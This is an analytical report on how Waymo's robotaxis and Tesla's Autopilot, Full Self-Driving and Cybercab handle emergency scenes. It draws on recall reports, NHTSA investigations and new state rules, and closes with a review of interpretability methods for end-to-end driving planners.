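Waymo's cars do not run on a single network that copies human drivers. In a December 2025 blog post, Waymo described a large model from which it derives the smaller models in its cars. Parts of the model pass each other arrays of numbers with no assigned meaning, as in an end-to-end policy, but they also produce lists of objects and road features that a person can read. Separate software checks the proposed path before the car follows it.

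The recall reports, which Waymo writes and NHTSA publishes, describe some of the software's other parts. One predicts what other road users intend to do, and another is meant to keep the car out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. Waymo can also change the maps, or bar the cars from certain roads in bad weather, without retraining anything.

Senator Edward Markey (2026) asked seven companies about their remote assistance staff, who help cars from a distance. When a car meets a dangerous or uncertain situation, these staff give it guidance or approve its planned action, but they generally don't steer. The companies refused to tell Markey how often this happens, so outsiders cannot tell how many emergency scenes the software handles by itself.

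Waymo's researchers have trained planning software on human driving since at least 2018, and found that copying alone was not enough. But the software in the taxis may differ a good deal from the research models, and Waymo has not published how much of a taxi's choice of path comes from recordings of human drivers, practice in a simulator or rules.

### What Waymo has told regulators

A recall report has a space for the cause of the defect. Waymo left it blank in all three reports discussed here, which were about school buses, floods and work zones, although elsewhere on the form it explained some of what went wrong.

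The fullest explanation concerns school buses. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo describes cars that stopped for a bus with its red lights flashing and then set off again too early. It traces this to a single chain of events:

1. In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new way of predicting what other road users intend to do.
2. With this change, the software sometimes calculated that the waiting car was in the way of the bus or of another priority vehicle.
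3. A feature meant to keep the car from obstructing such vehicles then made it move off, past the bus.

The feature had not caused this behaviour until Waymo changed the predictions that fed into it. The company responded by stopping the feature from overriding the duty to wait for a school bus. The case suggests that making the cars clear the way more readily is not enough to solve the problem of blocked ambulances, since that same tendency sent them past the buses.

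Even this explanation may have been incomplete. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed, and most of the violations it is examining happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says that in freeway work zones its software wrongly put avoiding other freeway hazards first "and/or" did not recognise the work zone. The first possibility is a planning fault, in which the software registers the cones but gives more weight to something else, such as a fast vehicle behind. The second is a perception fault. This wording leaves open which fault occurred, or whether some cars had one and some the other. Waymo had restricted freeway driving in May until it could identify the root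 causes, but it used the same wording in its first report to NHTSA on 17 June and in the update of 2 July, after the cars had returned to the freeways.

The remedy addressed both possibilities. Waymo improved the recognition of work zones, gave them higher priority over other hazards, and made the car slow down when it might be inside one. It also improved the handling of planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help. Making all these changes at once was a sensible way to reduce the risk quickly, but it meant that even a complete success would not have shown which fault was responsible.

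### Perception, planning, maps and people

The stated causes fall into different parts of the system, and a repair to one part will not fix another.

| Case | What went wrong, according to Waymo or the available records | Where the fault lay |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix ramps, April 2026 | The cars did not recognise signs closing the ramps | Perception, and advance information about closures |
| Bay Area cones, May 2026 | The cars gave priority to other hazards, failed to recognise the work zone, or both | Planning or perception |
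| School buses, autumn 2025 | A new prediction method set off the feature for clearing the way | Prediction and planning |
| Flooded road, April 2026 | The car detected the water and slowed down without stopping | Planning |
| Officer at a junction, May 2026 | The car moved off after losing sight of the officer | Memory |
| Power cut, December 2025 | The cars waited for help and staff could not keep up | Planning and remote assistance |

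The flood case is the clearest evidence that better cameras would not prevent every failure. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross but continued at reduced speed. As an interim fix, Waymo used weather limits and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads that might flood.

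Maps can do the same for planned roadworks. The Phoenix closures were planned, so the cars could have avoided them without reading any signs if they had received the information in time. If firefighters closed a street two minutes ago, the closure is not on any map, so the car depends on what it can detect and on whether anyone has told the company.

A driverless car can stop for an officer, then fail to retain the instruction once the officer is out of view. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) relays Waymo's description of a crash on 8 May 2026. The car stopped when an officer signalled it to, but crossing traffic then hid the officer and the junction looked clear. The car rolled forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. An NHTSA crash record, probably of the same event, describes a Waymo in Austin that month driving at 8 mph at a junction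 where police were directing traffic. The crash caused damage but no reported injuries.

A human driver who briefly loses sight of an officer remembers the order to stop, but driving software may not retain it. Bagnell's tree-dodging drone had a similar weakness. Both learned and handwritten software can have this flaw. For example, an engineer might write the rule "stay stopped while an officer signals stop" without covering the case where the officer is hidden.

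### How far copying is to blame

None of Waymo's explanations mentions imitation or a shortage of training examples. This is only weak evidence that imitation played no part, because a recall report describes what the car did wrong and how the company will correct it, and has no section on how the engineers trained the software. The details of each case are more informative.

Imitation of human drivers does not explain well why the Waymos stopped during the power cut. Human drivers at a dark traffic light edge forward and take turns, so a car that copied them closely would have done the same. The Waymos stopped because the company had taught them to stop when a situation was unclear, and they stayed there because nobody answered their requests for help. The failure came from caution and staffing, although training on more recordings might have made the cars able to handle more unclear situations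 without help.

Copying may have contributed to the school bus errors through the software's predictions. Waymo's published forecasting models learn from recordings of how other road users move, so a model trained this way could have produced the mistaken forecast about the bus. Waymo has not said whether the new method was trained this way. Waymo says it designed the feature that then moved the car.

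The traffic break looks most like the failure that critics of imitation expect. In nearly all freeway recordings, a driver who comes up behind a slow vehicle with open road beside it passes. Drivers seldom meet a patrol car weaving across all the lanes, and when they do, they should stay behind it. A model that had learned the common pattern would try to pass, as the Waymo did. A handwritten planner with a rule for overtaking slow vehicles and no exception for traffic breaks would do the same, so the video is consistent with either explanation.

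Driving into shallow water at reduced speed is similarly ambiguous. A model could have learned it from people, who do it often, but an engineer might equally have set the car to slow down in proportion to the estimated depth.

To blame copying in any of these cases, an investigator would have to show that the bad choice came from a part of the software trained on human driving, and then check what the recordings of that driving contained. If the recorded drivers had often met traffic breaks and stayed behind, a lack of examples could not explain the choice. The most direct test would be to retrain the model with more such scenes, change nothing else and replay the event. Waymo can run that test, and may have done so, but it has published no such results for the incidents above. There is good reason to think that driverless cars handle emergency scenes poorly, but so far the evidence that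 imitation is the cause is weak.

### Rules for clearing the road

California has made rules to address two problems that the power cut exposed. Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, and emergency officials can send an electronic order for driverless cars to leave an area or stay out of it.

The 30-second rule would have saved dispatchers some of their time on the phone in December 2025, but it limits only how long a responder waits for an answer, and moving the car can take much longer. An order to keep out should be fairly easy to obey, since the company can close streets on the car's map. An order to leave is harder to obey for a car that has already stopped because its software cannot find an acceptable path. Both kinds of order suit wildfires and large building fires, which last for hours. They would have done little to help the ambulance in Austin, where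 crews arrived within 57 seconds, before an official could reasonably have drawn a boundary and sent it out.

For those first minutes, responders still rely on the car's own behaviour or improvise. Officers in Austin have learned to knock on the window of an empty Waymo so that it contacts its support staff. One of them, William White, told Fast Company that the cars do not always cause problems, but that the problems they do cause are much harder to sort out than those with a human driver.

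EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) describes new regulations that require companies to hold a licence and have a plan for emergency response. If a plan fails, the state can restrict the company's licence, much as California restricted Waymo's permit to ban its cars from freeways. That ban immediately removed the cars from freeway work zones but did not improve how they drive.

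San Francisco uses electronic boundaries to keep robotaxis away from large events. Lurie's administration now believes that the cars work well in ordinary conditions but fail in unusual ones, and Lurie wants companies to prove that their cars can cope before they deploy them. The opinion piece in Streetsblog USA proposes that the federal performance standards cover unusual conditions, such as an officer waving traffic through against the signal. Companies would also have to log what remote staff do and define what they may authorise.

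It is unknown whether the state rules have shortened any delays. A fair check would compare how long cars blocked responders before and after the rules took effect, but the public cannot do this while Waymo keeps the length of its stoppages confidential. The November incidents on California's freeways don't show whether the rules work, because a faster answer on the phone or an order to clear an emergency scene would not have kept a car from driving between cones.

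## Consumer cars that run end-to-end software

Waymo's taxis mix learned and handwritten parts, so it is hard to tell whether copying human drivers caused any of their mistakes. Some consumer cars come closer to a single network trained on human driving, the best known being Teslas with Full Self-Driving (FSD). There is little evidence of how these Teslas behave at emergency scenes, because a person supervises each car and Tesla withholds most details of its crashes.

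### Which cars use it

Tesla has sold two kinds of driver assistance. Autopilot steers to stay in the lane and uses cruise control that keeps its distance from the car in front. FSD also handles junctions, turns and traffic lights. Both are Level 2 systems, which means the car steers and brakes, but the driver must watch the road throughout and take over when necessary.

Tesla released FSD version 12 to customers in early 2024. According to the release notes, a single end-to-end network now drove the car on city streets. The network was trained on millions of video clips and replaced more than 300,000 lines of handwritten code. Highway driving used the older software until late 2024.

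Tesla trains its network to imitate clips of human driving, but it also has other training methods. In October 2025 Ashok Elluswamy, who runs the company's AI software team, described a learned simulator in which Tesla tests new models and can train them by reinforcement learning. Tesla has not disclosed how much of the car's behaviour comes from imitation, what the reward is based on, or which handwritten checks remain.

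The British company Wayve supplies driving software to carmakers. It describes its product as a single end-to-end model and also demonstrates a model that comments on its own driving. Nissan plans to use Wayve's software in its driver assistance from the 2027 financial year, so there is no long record yet of ordinary owners using it.

The leading Chinese systems each combine several models. In 2024 XPeng presented separate networks for perception and planning, plus a large language model to interpret the scene. Li Auto paired a fast end-to-end network with a slower model that processes images and text to guide driving in complicated situations, and later added reinforcement learning in a simulator. Huawei used separate networks for perception and planning and added a third for safety. None of these companies has published enough for an outsider to work out how much of the driving is copied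 from humans.

### Autopilot and parked emergency vehicles

The best-documented crashes of driver-assistance cars at emergency scenes happened before Tesla switched to end-to-end driving. In August 2021 NHTSA opened an investigation into eleven crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot had hit vehicles stopped at such scenes, mostly where crews were dealing with an earlier collision. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) reports that investigators dropped one case because the vehicle the Tesla hit had been parked out of traffic with its lights off. They added six that they learned of later, some involving trucks that carry a crash cushion to protect road crews. The resulting 16 crashes injured 15 people and killed one.

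All 16 crashes happened on controlled-access highways. Where video existed, it showed that the driver could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds before impact, which at 65 mph is more than 230 metres. Investigators had detailed data for eleven of the crashes. All eleven drivers had their hands on the wheel, yet none took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact. In nine of the eleven cases, the car gave no warning about the driver's attention until the last minute before impact, and in four of those it gave none during the final period of Autopilot use. These drivers were mostly meeting the car's requirement to hold the wheel, but that did not prevent the crashes.

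NHTSA picked these cases because a Tesla had hit something. They show how such crashes unfold, but not how many emergency scenes Autopilot passed safely or whether people driving without it would have done better.

The investigation later widened to all kinds of Autopilot crash. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) covers 956 crashes reported by 30 August 2023. The agency set aside 489, for example because another driver was at fault or the data were too poor, and sorted the other 467 into three groups:

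| Type of crash | Number |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver had time to avoid or hit less hard | 211 |
| The driver switched off the steering by accident and the car left the road | 111 |
| The car left a slippery road | 145 |

Fourteen people died in these 467 crashes. The document does not break down the 211 crashes by what the Tesla hit, so how many of them involved emergency vehicles is unknown.

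NHTSA concluded that Autopilot did so much of the driving that people trusted it, and that its checks on whether they were paying attention were weak. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023. The recall update made warnings more prominent and, Teslarati reports, could suspend the steering feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. These changes were aimed at the driver and would not have helped the car detect a parked fire engine.

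NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024 but immediately opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies automated vehicle safety, told Fortune (2024) that he found it hard to believe much analysis had gone into the remedy.

All of these crashes happened before version 12 reached customers, so end-to-end driving did not cause them. If anything, they show that a Tesla running the older software could hit a parked police car.

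### Investigations of Full Self-Driving

In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating FSD for breaking traffic laws. Its *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. In the most common kinds, the car ran a red light or moved into an oncoming lane. Some of the cars that ran a red light had first stopped for it. Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests a repeatable fault, and Tesla has since taken steps to fix the problem there.

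Copying human drivers could cause a car to set off on red. If drivers in the recordings usually start moving when the cars beside them do, a network could learn to follow those cars instead of the light, an error called causal confusion. It would then go too early wherever the neighbouring lane gets its green first. But a car that mistook the neighbouring lane's signal for its own would do the same.

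NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a letter sent to Tesla that December, asks for data that could show whether the software misread the light or made a planning error. For every crash, the agency wanted a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation, including the colour the software had assigned to the light and the path it had planned. If the software had the colour right and planned to go anyway, the fault was in the planning.

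The same letter covers rail crossings. Senator Markey's office had urged NHTSA to investigate FSD's behavior at crossings after NBC News found at least six Tesla owners who had crashed or nearly crashed near train tracks while using it. Videos showed cars passing warning signs and failing to respond to active gates. A plausible cause is a shortage of training examples that show drivers stopping, since most recorded drives over a crossing involve no train, but nobody outside Tesla has tested this.

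An older investigation, opened in October 2024, concerns glare, dust and other conditions that spoil the camera image. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) counts nine crashes, one fatal. FSD is supposed to detect degraded images and warn the driver, but in the crashes NHTSA reviewed, it either failed to detect the problem or warned the driver only just before impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla calculated that an improved detector might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. Smoke from a burning building would presumably spoil the image too.

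The fatal crash happened in November 2023, before version 12 reached customers, so this investigation covers both old and new software. NHTSA upgraded it in March 2026 to an engineering analysis, which now covers about 3.2 million cars. When the Autopilot case reached that stage, Fortune (2022) reported that the agency usually decides within a year whether there should be a recall. NHTSA was still asking Tesla for more information in July (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026).

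Outsiders can check little of this because nearly all of the 55 documents in the public file were either blacked out or requests from Tesla to black out documents, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*.

### A patrol car on a closed freeway

Just before midnight on 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove into four closed lanes of Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car. Cones, flares and flashing lights marked the closure. The two officers in the patrol car, who were dealing with an earlier fatal crash, were seriously hurt. The 22-year-old driver told investigators he had been asleep with FSD switched on.

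If he is right, this is the clearest known case of FSD failing at an emergency scene. However, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* points out that his statement is the main evidence so far that FSD was on, and a driver who has just injured two police officers has a reason to blame the car. The highway patrol has not released the software version. In a similar case in Fullerton, California, in June 2024, a driver who had been on his phone said his Tesla was in "self-drive" mode when it hit a parked police car, but the police did not confirm which system, if any, was on.

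If the driver's account is accurate, the Fairfield crash involved two failures. The driving software went through the cones, and the driver-monitoring system did not stop a sleeping man from using it. Only the first failure could be related to how the car learned to drive, and it may instead have been a perception fault. The flashing lights might have made the software stop detecting the patrol car, as happened with the object detectors that Feldman and colleagues tested.

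Other fatal crashes are harder still to interpret. OhMyGeek!'s *Tesla confirma que Autopilot estaba activado en dos choques fatales* (2026) describes two crashes in October 2025, one in Florida and one in Arizona, in which other vehicles hit a Tesla that had stopped on a freeway. Tesla's reports to NHTSA list a speed of 0 mph and mark driver assistance as "Verified Engaged" shortly before impact. Tesla withheld its accounts of the crashes and the software versions, so the public cannot tell whether the cars were using Autopilot or FSD, or why they stopped. The software may have braked for no reason, or the driver may have fallen ill. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, report more cases with redacted records.

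Confirmation that the system was engaged does not prove that the software was in control. In a Texas crash that killed a 76-year-old woman in her home, federal investigators found that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down. Campbell (2026), in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, says the system was FSD, while Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* calls it Autopilot.

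### How a supervisor changes the record

A supervising driver prevents some of the software's failures and thereby keeps them out of the crash statistics. Suppose the software makes $e$ dangerous errors per million miles and the driver catches a share $c$ of them. The number of crashes per million miles is then

$$e\,(1-c)$$

As software improves, drivers have less to do and tend to watch less closely, so $c$ can fall along with $e$. Here is an invented example:

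| Software | Dangerous errors | Share caught | Takeovers | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 100 | 99% | 99 | 1 |
| Newer | 10 | 90% | 9 | 1 |

The newer software is ten times better, but the crash rate has not changed, so someone looking only at crashes would conclude that the update had achieved nothing. Without a driver, the older version would crash 100 times per million miles, yet the same person might also conclude that either version was ready to drive alone.

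Counting takeovers reveals more of what the software does than counting crashes. In 2024, the testing firm AMCI drove a Tesla on FSD for 1,000 miles and had to intervene more than 75 times, or about once every 13 miles, according to *Tesla FSD gets worse at driving, NHTSA opens new investigation*. The car's errors included running a red light and crossing into oncoming traffic. While crash counts understate the danger, takeover counts overstate it, because a cautious tester will sometimes intervene when the car would have recovered without help.

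### Would a before-and-after comparison work?

Version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software replaced handwritten driving code with a learned network in cars already on the road, so comparing failures before and after the change could serve as a natural experiment. The information NHTSA demanded in December 2025 is a good start: miles driven each month with FSD on, the software version in each incident, and Tesla's view of whether an attentive driver could have prevented each crash.

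A change in the crash rate in spring 2024 could come from any of three events. The Autopilot recall, with its stricter warnings, came in December 2023. Version 12 spread during the following months, and in April 2024 Tesla halved the monthly price of FSD to $99, which probably brought in less experienced users. For highways, where the Autopilot crashes into emergency vehicles happened, a before-and-after comparison needs a later dividing date because cars kept using the old software there.

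Tesla released version 12 in stages, so for some weeks similar cars in the same cities were running different versions. Comparing those cars would largely remove the effect of the price cut and the recall. The comparison would require mileage broken down by software version and type of road, which NHTSA's request for mileage does not specify. It would also require data on every takeover, ideally with a simulation of what the car would have done if the driver had not intervened.

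Comparing how the old and new software handle emergency scenes also requires knowing how many such scenes cars on each version met. Tesla could estimate this by searching its recordings for flashing lights. If cars on the old software had needed rescuing at 200 of 10,000 scenes, and cars on the new software at 400 of 10,000, that would be evidence against the new software. It would still not prove that imitation was the cause, because the two versions also differ in other ways, such as their training data and how they interpret camera images.

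Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying all crashes uniformly, and the agency believes some may have gone unreported as a result. NHTSA is separately investigating how Tesla reports crashes.

### The case the makers make

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argues that FSD already saves many lives and that statistics confirm it. iXBT.com's *Точно безопаснее людей?* (2026) quotes him in Russian as saying that even if the technology prevented 90 per cent of road deaths, people would sue Tesla over the other 10 per cent, while most of those it saved would never know. He is right that prevented crashes are invisible. Tesla publishes figures in which cars on FSD travel several times as far between serious collisions as the average American driver. But those figures cover a person and the software working together, in fairly new cars, and do not report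 emergencies separately.

Tesla argues that nobody could write rules for every unusual scene, but that a network can learn to handle them from a fleet of millions of cars. Elluswamy's examples include a car that waited for chickens to cross the road. In its release notes for version 14, in late 2025, Tesla announced that FSD would now pull over or yield for emergency vehicles, and that the network now handled route planning so that the car could respond to blocked roads as it encountered them. These are the right abilities to add, but Tesla has published no count of how often the car yields when it should. Some owners' videos show cars yielding to ambulances, but owners choose which videos to post, just as Tesla chose its examples.

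Wayve puts more emphasis on driving in new places. It reported in 2025 that about 500 hours of American driving were enough to adapt a model trained mainly in Britain, where people drive on the left. This is good evidence that such a model learns more than the particular streets in its recordings. But nearly all of those 500 hours must have been ordinary traffic. Every minute of American driving contains an example of keeping right, so keeping right is easier to learn than what to do when a police officer waves the car onto the wrong side of the road.

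### Taxis without a steering wheel

Tesla said in 2025 that it would use FSD in driverless taxis, and that June it started a service in Austin using ordinary Model Ys, at first with an employee on board. On 3 September 2026 it added the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. Dozens of Cybercabs went onto the streets that day, according to Condon's *Musk launches steering-wheel-free taxi service in bet riders lose 'no control' fears*.

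These taxis have no driver to catch errors, so a failure is more likely to have visible consequences, and their record should eventually show more clearly what the software can do. There is little evidence so far. A petition to NHTSA alleges that Tesla's taxis speed in school zones, but NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists only four incidents and no crashes, and the agency has not yet decided whether to investigate. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) describes another inquiry, into how Tesla certified that a car without ordinary controls meets federal standards.

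Firefighters in Austin are more worried about moving a Cybercab than about how it drives. When a Waymo stopped in front of an ambulance there in March, a police officer got in and drove it away. Nobody can do that with a Cybercab, so responders have to use its touchscreen. Fire Captain Matthew McElearney told NBC News that the touchscreen could fail in many ways, for instance if the user's hands are gloved or sweaty, the screen is cracked or there is no power. If it fails, responders must call Tesla and be ready to hold a badge up to a camera on the side of the car before a person will help, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Cybercab's Touchscreen Is Already Proving To Be A Problem*. Texas firefighters have asked federal regulators to require steering wheels in self-driving cars, as Wilkins (2026) reports in *Firefighters Say There's a Glaring Issue With Tesla's Cybercab*.

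Tesla trained the city's crews to direct the cars and to cut through the door hinges. Andre Jordan, a division chief in the department, told FOX 7 Austin in *Austin first responders train to handle Tesla Cybercabs as severe weather approaches* that he did not expect driverless cars to be a particular danger to the public, partly because there are so few of them. He was less sure how they would cope with floodwater. Jalopnik had found no report of a Cybercab getting in the way of an emergency, but a few dozen cars in their first weeks would not have encountered many emergencies.

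## Looking for reasons inside the network

A network that learned to drive by copying people doesn't store a reason for stopping that an engineer could look up. If a driver stopped because a firefighter raised a hand, the recording contains the stop and perhaps the hand, but not the fact that one caused the other. Any internal computation that reproduced the stop would have met the training objective.

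The network's internal values also have no labels. The planner that Gagvani and colleagues built summarizes the scene in a list of 384 numbers just before it proposes paths. Nobody assigned one of those numbers to fire engines, and a single number often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers have to work out afterwards what the values mean. An explanation based on them is faithful only if it names something that affected the decision. The best check is an intervention, in which researchers change one thing, keep everything else fixed, and see whether the plan changes.

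### Heat maps

A heat map colours the camera image according to how much each region contributed to the network's output. One method calculates how much the output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. Another displays the network's feature maps, grids with high values wherever the image contains a pattern the network has learned to detect.

Mirzaie and Rosenhahn (2025), in *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, changed the training of a behaviour-cloned planner to make its feature maps easier to read. Ordinarily, many of the maps highlight the same places. The researchers rescaled the values so that $s^l_{ij}$ is the share of map $l$'s activity at position $(i,j)$, with more weight for busier maps, and added this term to the loss:

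$$L_{\text{div}}=-\sum_{i,j}\max_l\, s^l_{ij}$$

The term is lowest when the maps concentrate on different parts of the image. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn report that clearer maps were associated with fewer traffic violations in the CARLA simulator.

This correlation does not show that the maps explain the driving. The extra term changed both what the network learned and how its maps looked, and more varied features could reduce violations even if nobody displayed them as maps. The researchers judged the maps partly by their overlap with reference regions, such as the outlines of objects. A map could pass that test by highlighting a fire engine even if the network was braking for the traffic light behind it.

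Heat maps can mislead even when the calculation behind them is correct. In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) point out that a network may respond to the lighting or layout of a whole scene, which has no single location to highlight. It may also respond to something outside the image, such as the car's speed. In one planner they studied, the structure of the image-processing layers produced strong highlighting in the centre of the picture, which could hide the real signal.

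### Attention maps

Many newer planners use attention, a calculation in which each part of the output draws information from the inputs in different proportions, called attention weights. In a planner that works from a list of objects, every object gets a set of these weights. Engineers often treat them as a measure of how important each object is, partly because the network computes them anyway.

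Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, tested this interpretation on PlanT 2.0 in more than 80,000 simulated scenes. They removed one object at a time and ran the planner again. If removing object $o$ changed the planned speed by $\Delta v_o$ and shifted the path by $d_o$ on average, its relevance was

$$R_o=\max\left(\frac{\Delta v_o}{2.0\text{ m/s}},\;\frac{d_o}{1.5\text{ m}}\right)$$

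An object counted as relevant if $R_o$ exceeded 1. The limits are this high because PlanT 2.0's plan can change when the same objects are listed in a different order. In 99 per cent of cases, reordering changed the plan by less than these limits.

The researchers then ranked the objects by attention and flagged those above the first sharp drop in attention. The table gives results for the weights summed across the whole network.

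| Road | Relevant objects found, one in scene | Relevant objects found, two in scene | Flagged objects that were relevant, one flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, single lane | 98.3% | No such scenes | 27.9% |
| Straight, several lanes | 90.5% | 48.6% | 25.1% |
| Junction, single lane | 85.5% | 48.1% | 52.0% |
| Junction, several lanes | 85.3% | 47.6% | 50.9% |

The first two columns use a lenient cut-off and the last column uses a strict one, so no single setting produced all of these results.

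On a single-lane road, attention nearly always highlighted the vehicle ahead. This was useful when that vehicle was slowing the car down, but attention also highlighted vehicles that made little difference. At one junction, it highlighted a car that was already leaving but not another that was crossing the planner's path. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez suggest this pattern comes from training, because PlanT 2.0 learned from a rule-based program that sets its speed by the vehicle directly ahead.

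The high limits probably make attention look less precise than it is, since an object that changed the speed by 1.5 metres a second counted as irrelevant. They do not explain the missed objects, all of which had a large effect. Removing objects one at a time can also miss relevant ones. If two fire engines stand one behind the other in the car's lane, removing either may leave the car stopped, so neither would count as relevant.

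### Detected objects and predicted paths

UniAD and similar planners can display the objects they detect and the paths they expect those objects to take. If a fire engine appears in the display, an engineer knows that the planner could have used that detection in choosing its route, but not whether it did.

*Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) shows how much useful information a learned planner can waste. Sixteen textbook planners received UniAD's detected objects, forecasts and road areas, but no detailed map. Nine of them drove better than UniAD's own learned planner. In one scene in the HUGSIM simulator, the learned planner kept driving and hit an obstacle after four seconds. All the planners used the same perception network and control software, so the differences came from the planning.

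The display can also change while the plan stays nearly the same. When Li and colleagues blanked out the VAD planner's cameras, its detected objects disappeared but its planned path hardly changed. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) cites that study as a reason to measure directly how much a planner relies on the scene.

In an extreme case, Motzkus and Bernhard found that removing the rear camera from a planner called iPad did not change the internal features they were studying. An ambulance approaching from behind could therefore be plainly visible in the footage and have no effect on the planned path. They think the network did not need the rear camera to do well on its training data, and suspect that other planners trained on the same data also make no use of theirs.

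### Splitting internal activity into features

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train on the internal values of a finished one. It rewrites those values as a combination of features, only a few of which can be active at once. If $x$ is the list of internal values for one scene, the autoencoder finds a list $z$, consisting mostly of zeros, such that

$$x\approx Dz$$

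Each column of $D$ is the pattern of internal values for one feature. Training makes the reconstruction as accurate as possible, but the autoencoder can use only a few features per scene, so each feature tends to stand for something recognisable. Researchers name a feature by looking at the scenes in which it is most active. In a concept layer, by contrast, engineers choose the names before training, and the network must compute its decision from the named units.

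Motzkus and Bernhard applied this method to GTRS, a planner that rates candidate paths separately for collisions, progress, traffic lights and other criteria. They found that an active feature does not always support the chosen path. In one scene, a feature for yellow road markings at left turns was highly active but counted against the chosen path, which went straight.

Another feature responded to a vehicle close ahead and influenced the traffic-light rating. This looks like causal confusion, because cars often queue at red lights and the network had apparently learned to use the queue as evidence about the light.

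Motzkus and Bernhard then switched off three features that seemed to affect several ratings badly. The planner's score on NAVSIM, a test based on recorded scenes, rose from 0.496 to 0.593, compared with 0.524 for the original planner without the autoencoder. The modified planner's score for staying on the road rose from 0.75 to 0.88, but its score for progress fell from 0.64 to 0.54, so it had become more cautious. The experiment shows that the three features affected the choice of path, but not what had been wrong with the driving, because they had selected the features by their effects rather than their meaning.

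### One planner examined in detail

Gagvani and colleagues provide the fullest set of tests so far. In their planner, a pretrained vision network divides the front camera image into 1,024 patches. A list of 384 numbers at first represents only the car's last four seconds of motion and a route command (left, right or straight on). The planner then adds information from the patches to this list in four rounds. It uses the final list to propose 50 paths, each five seconds long, estimates how far each is from the path a human took, and chooses the one with the smallest estimate.

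The team trained an autoencoder with 384 features, of which at most 24 could be active at once, on 415,663 scenes. They found four main groups of features that tended to be active together, corresponding to slow driving straight ahead, fast driving straight ahead, left turns and right turns. They could recover the route command with 98.3 per cent accuracy from the most active group alone.

The planner receives the route command as an input, so that figure shows only that the command is still readable in the final list, not that the features represent anything on the road. The team therefore ran 9,000 images with every combination of three route commands and two motion histories. The image alone accounted for 14.3 per cent of the variation in the features, and its interaction with the other inputs for a further 18.5 per cent. The remaining two-thirds came from the route command and the car's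 motion.

**Editing the image.** For 1,000 scenes, a vision-language model proposed a change where one was suitable, and an image editor drew it. The car's motion and route stayed the same. This produced 615 edited images, and the main analysis used these four kinds:

| Edit | Images |
|---|---|
| Green traffic light to red | 193 |
| Pedestrian added | 145 |
| Red traffic light to green | 95 |
| Stop sign added | 46 |

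In one example, changing a green light to red strongly altered a few features and changed the planned path from driving on to a full stop. This is much better evidence than a heat map that highlights the light. But the image editor sometimes made unwanted changes. In one image it added an oddly placed stop sign and deleted some parked cars. In another, the new stop sign was clear but barely shortened the planned path.

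The team also changed features directly, raising one at a time while leaving the others alone and letting the planner compute new paths. They call this steering, though it can affect braking as well as direction. They tested each feature in up to 64 scenes where it was naturally most active. Raising feature 137 increased braking in every scene tested, by about 0.7 standard deviations on average.

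Gagvani and colleagues then compared the two experiments. If a feature becomes more active when a light turns red and helps cause the car to brake, raising it by hand should also cause braking. The results agreed in direction in 61 per cent of cases, compared with about 50 per cent expected by chance. The correlation was 0.172, so the response to the edit accounted for only about 3 per cent of the variation in braking effects. "Weak" would be a fairer description of this link than "moderate", the term the researchers use. Some features may affect braking only in combination, which a test of single features would miss.

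Naming a feature after the scenes it appears in can mislead people about what it does. The researchers measured how each feature's activity varied with the planner's behaviour in unedited scenes, then compared this with the effect of raising the feature. The correlation between the two measures was 0.69 for sideways movement and 0.43 for braking, but −0.29 for how sharply the path curved. Someone who used the first measure to predict whether raising a feature would make the path curve more or less would have been right only 40 per cent of the time.

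**Using the features to correct the planner.** The team trained a small network on the features to improve the planner's choice among its 50 paths. This reduced the average error by 3.44 per cent, compared with 2.74 per cent when the network used the original 384 numbers instead. The features contain useful information, but the original numbers alone gave most of the improvement.

### Explaining a path by the rules it strains

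Another approach builds the vocabulary of the explanation into the training. Ye, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Explain While Planning*, started with a diffusion planner that had learned from human drives and works from a list of road users and a map. They then trained it further with penalties for breaking six rules, which cover collisions, lane boundaries, speed limits, the car's physical limits, comfort and progress along the route:

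$$L=L_{\text{imitation}}+0.004\sum_{i=1}^{6}w_i\,\tilde J_i$$

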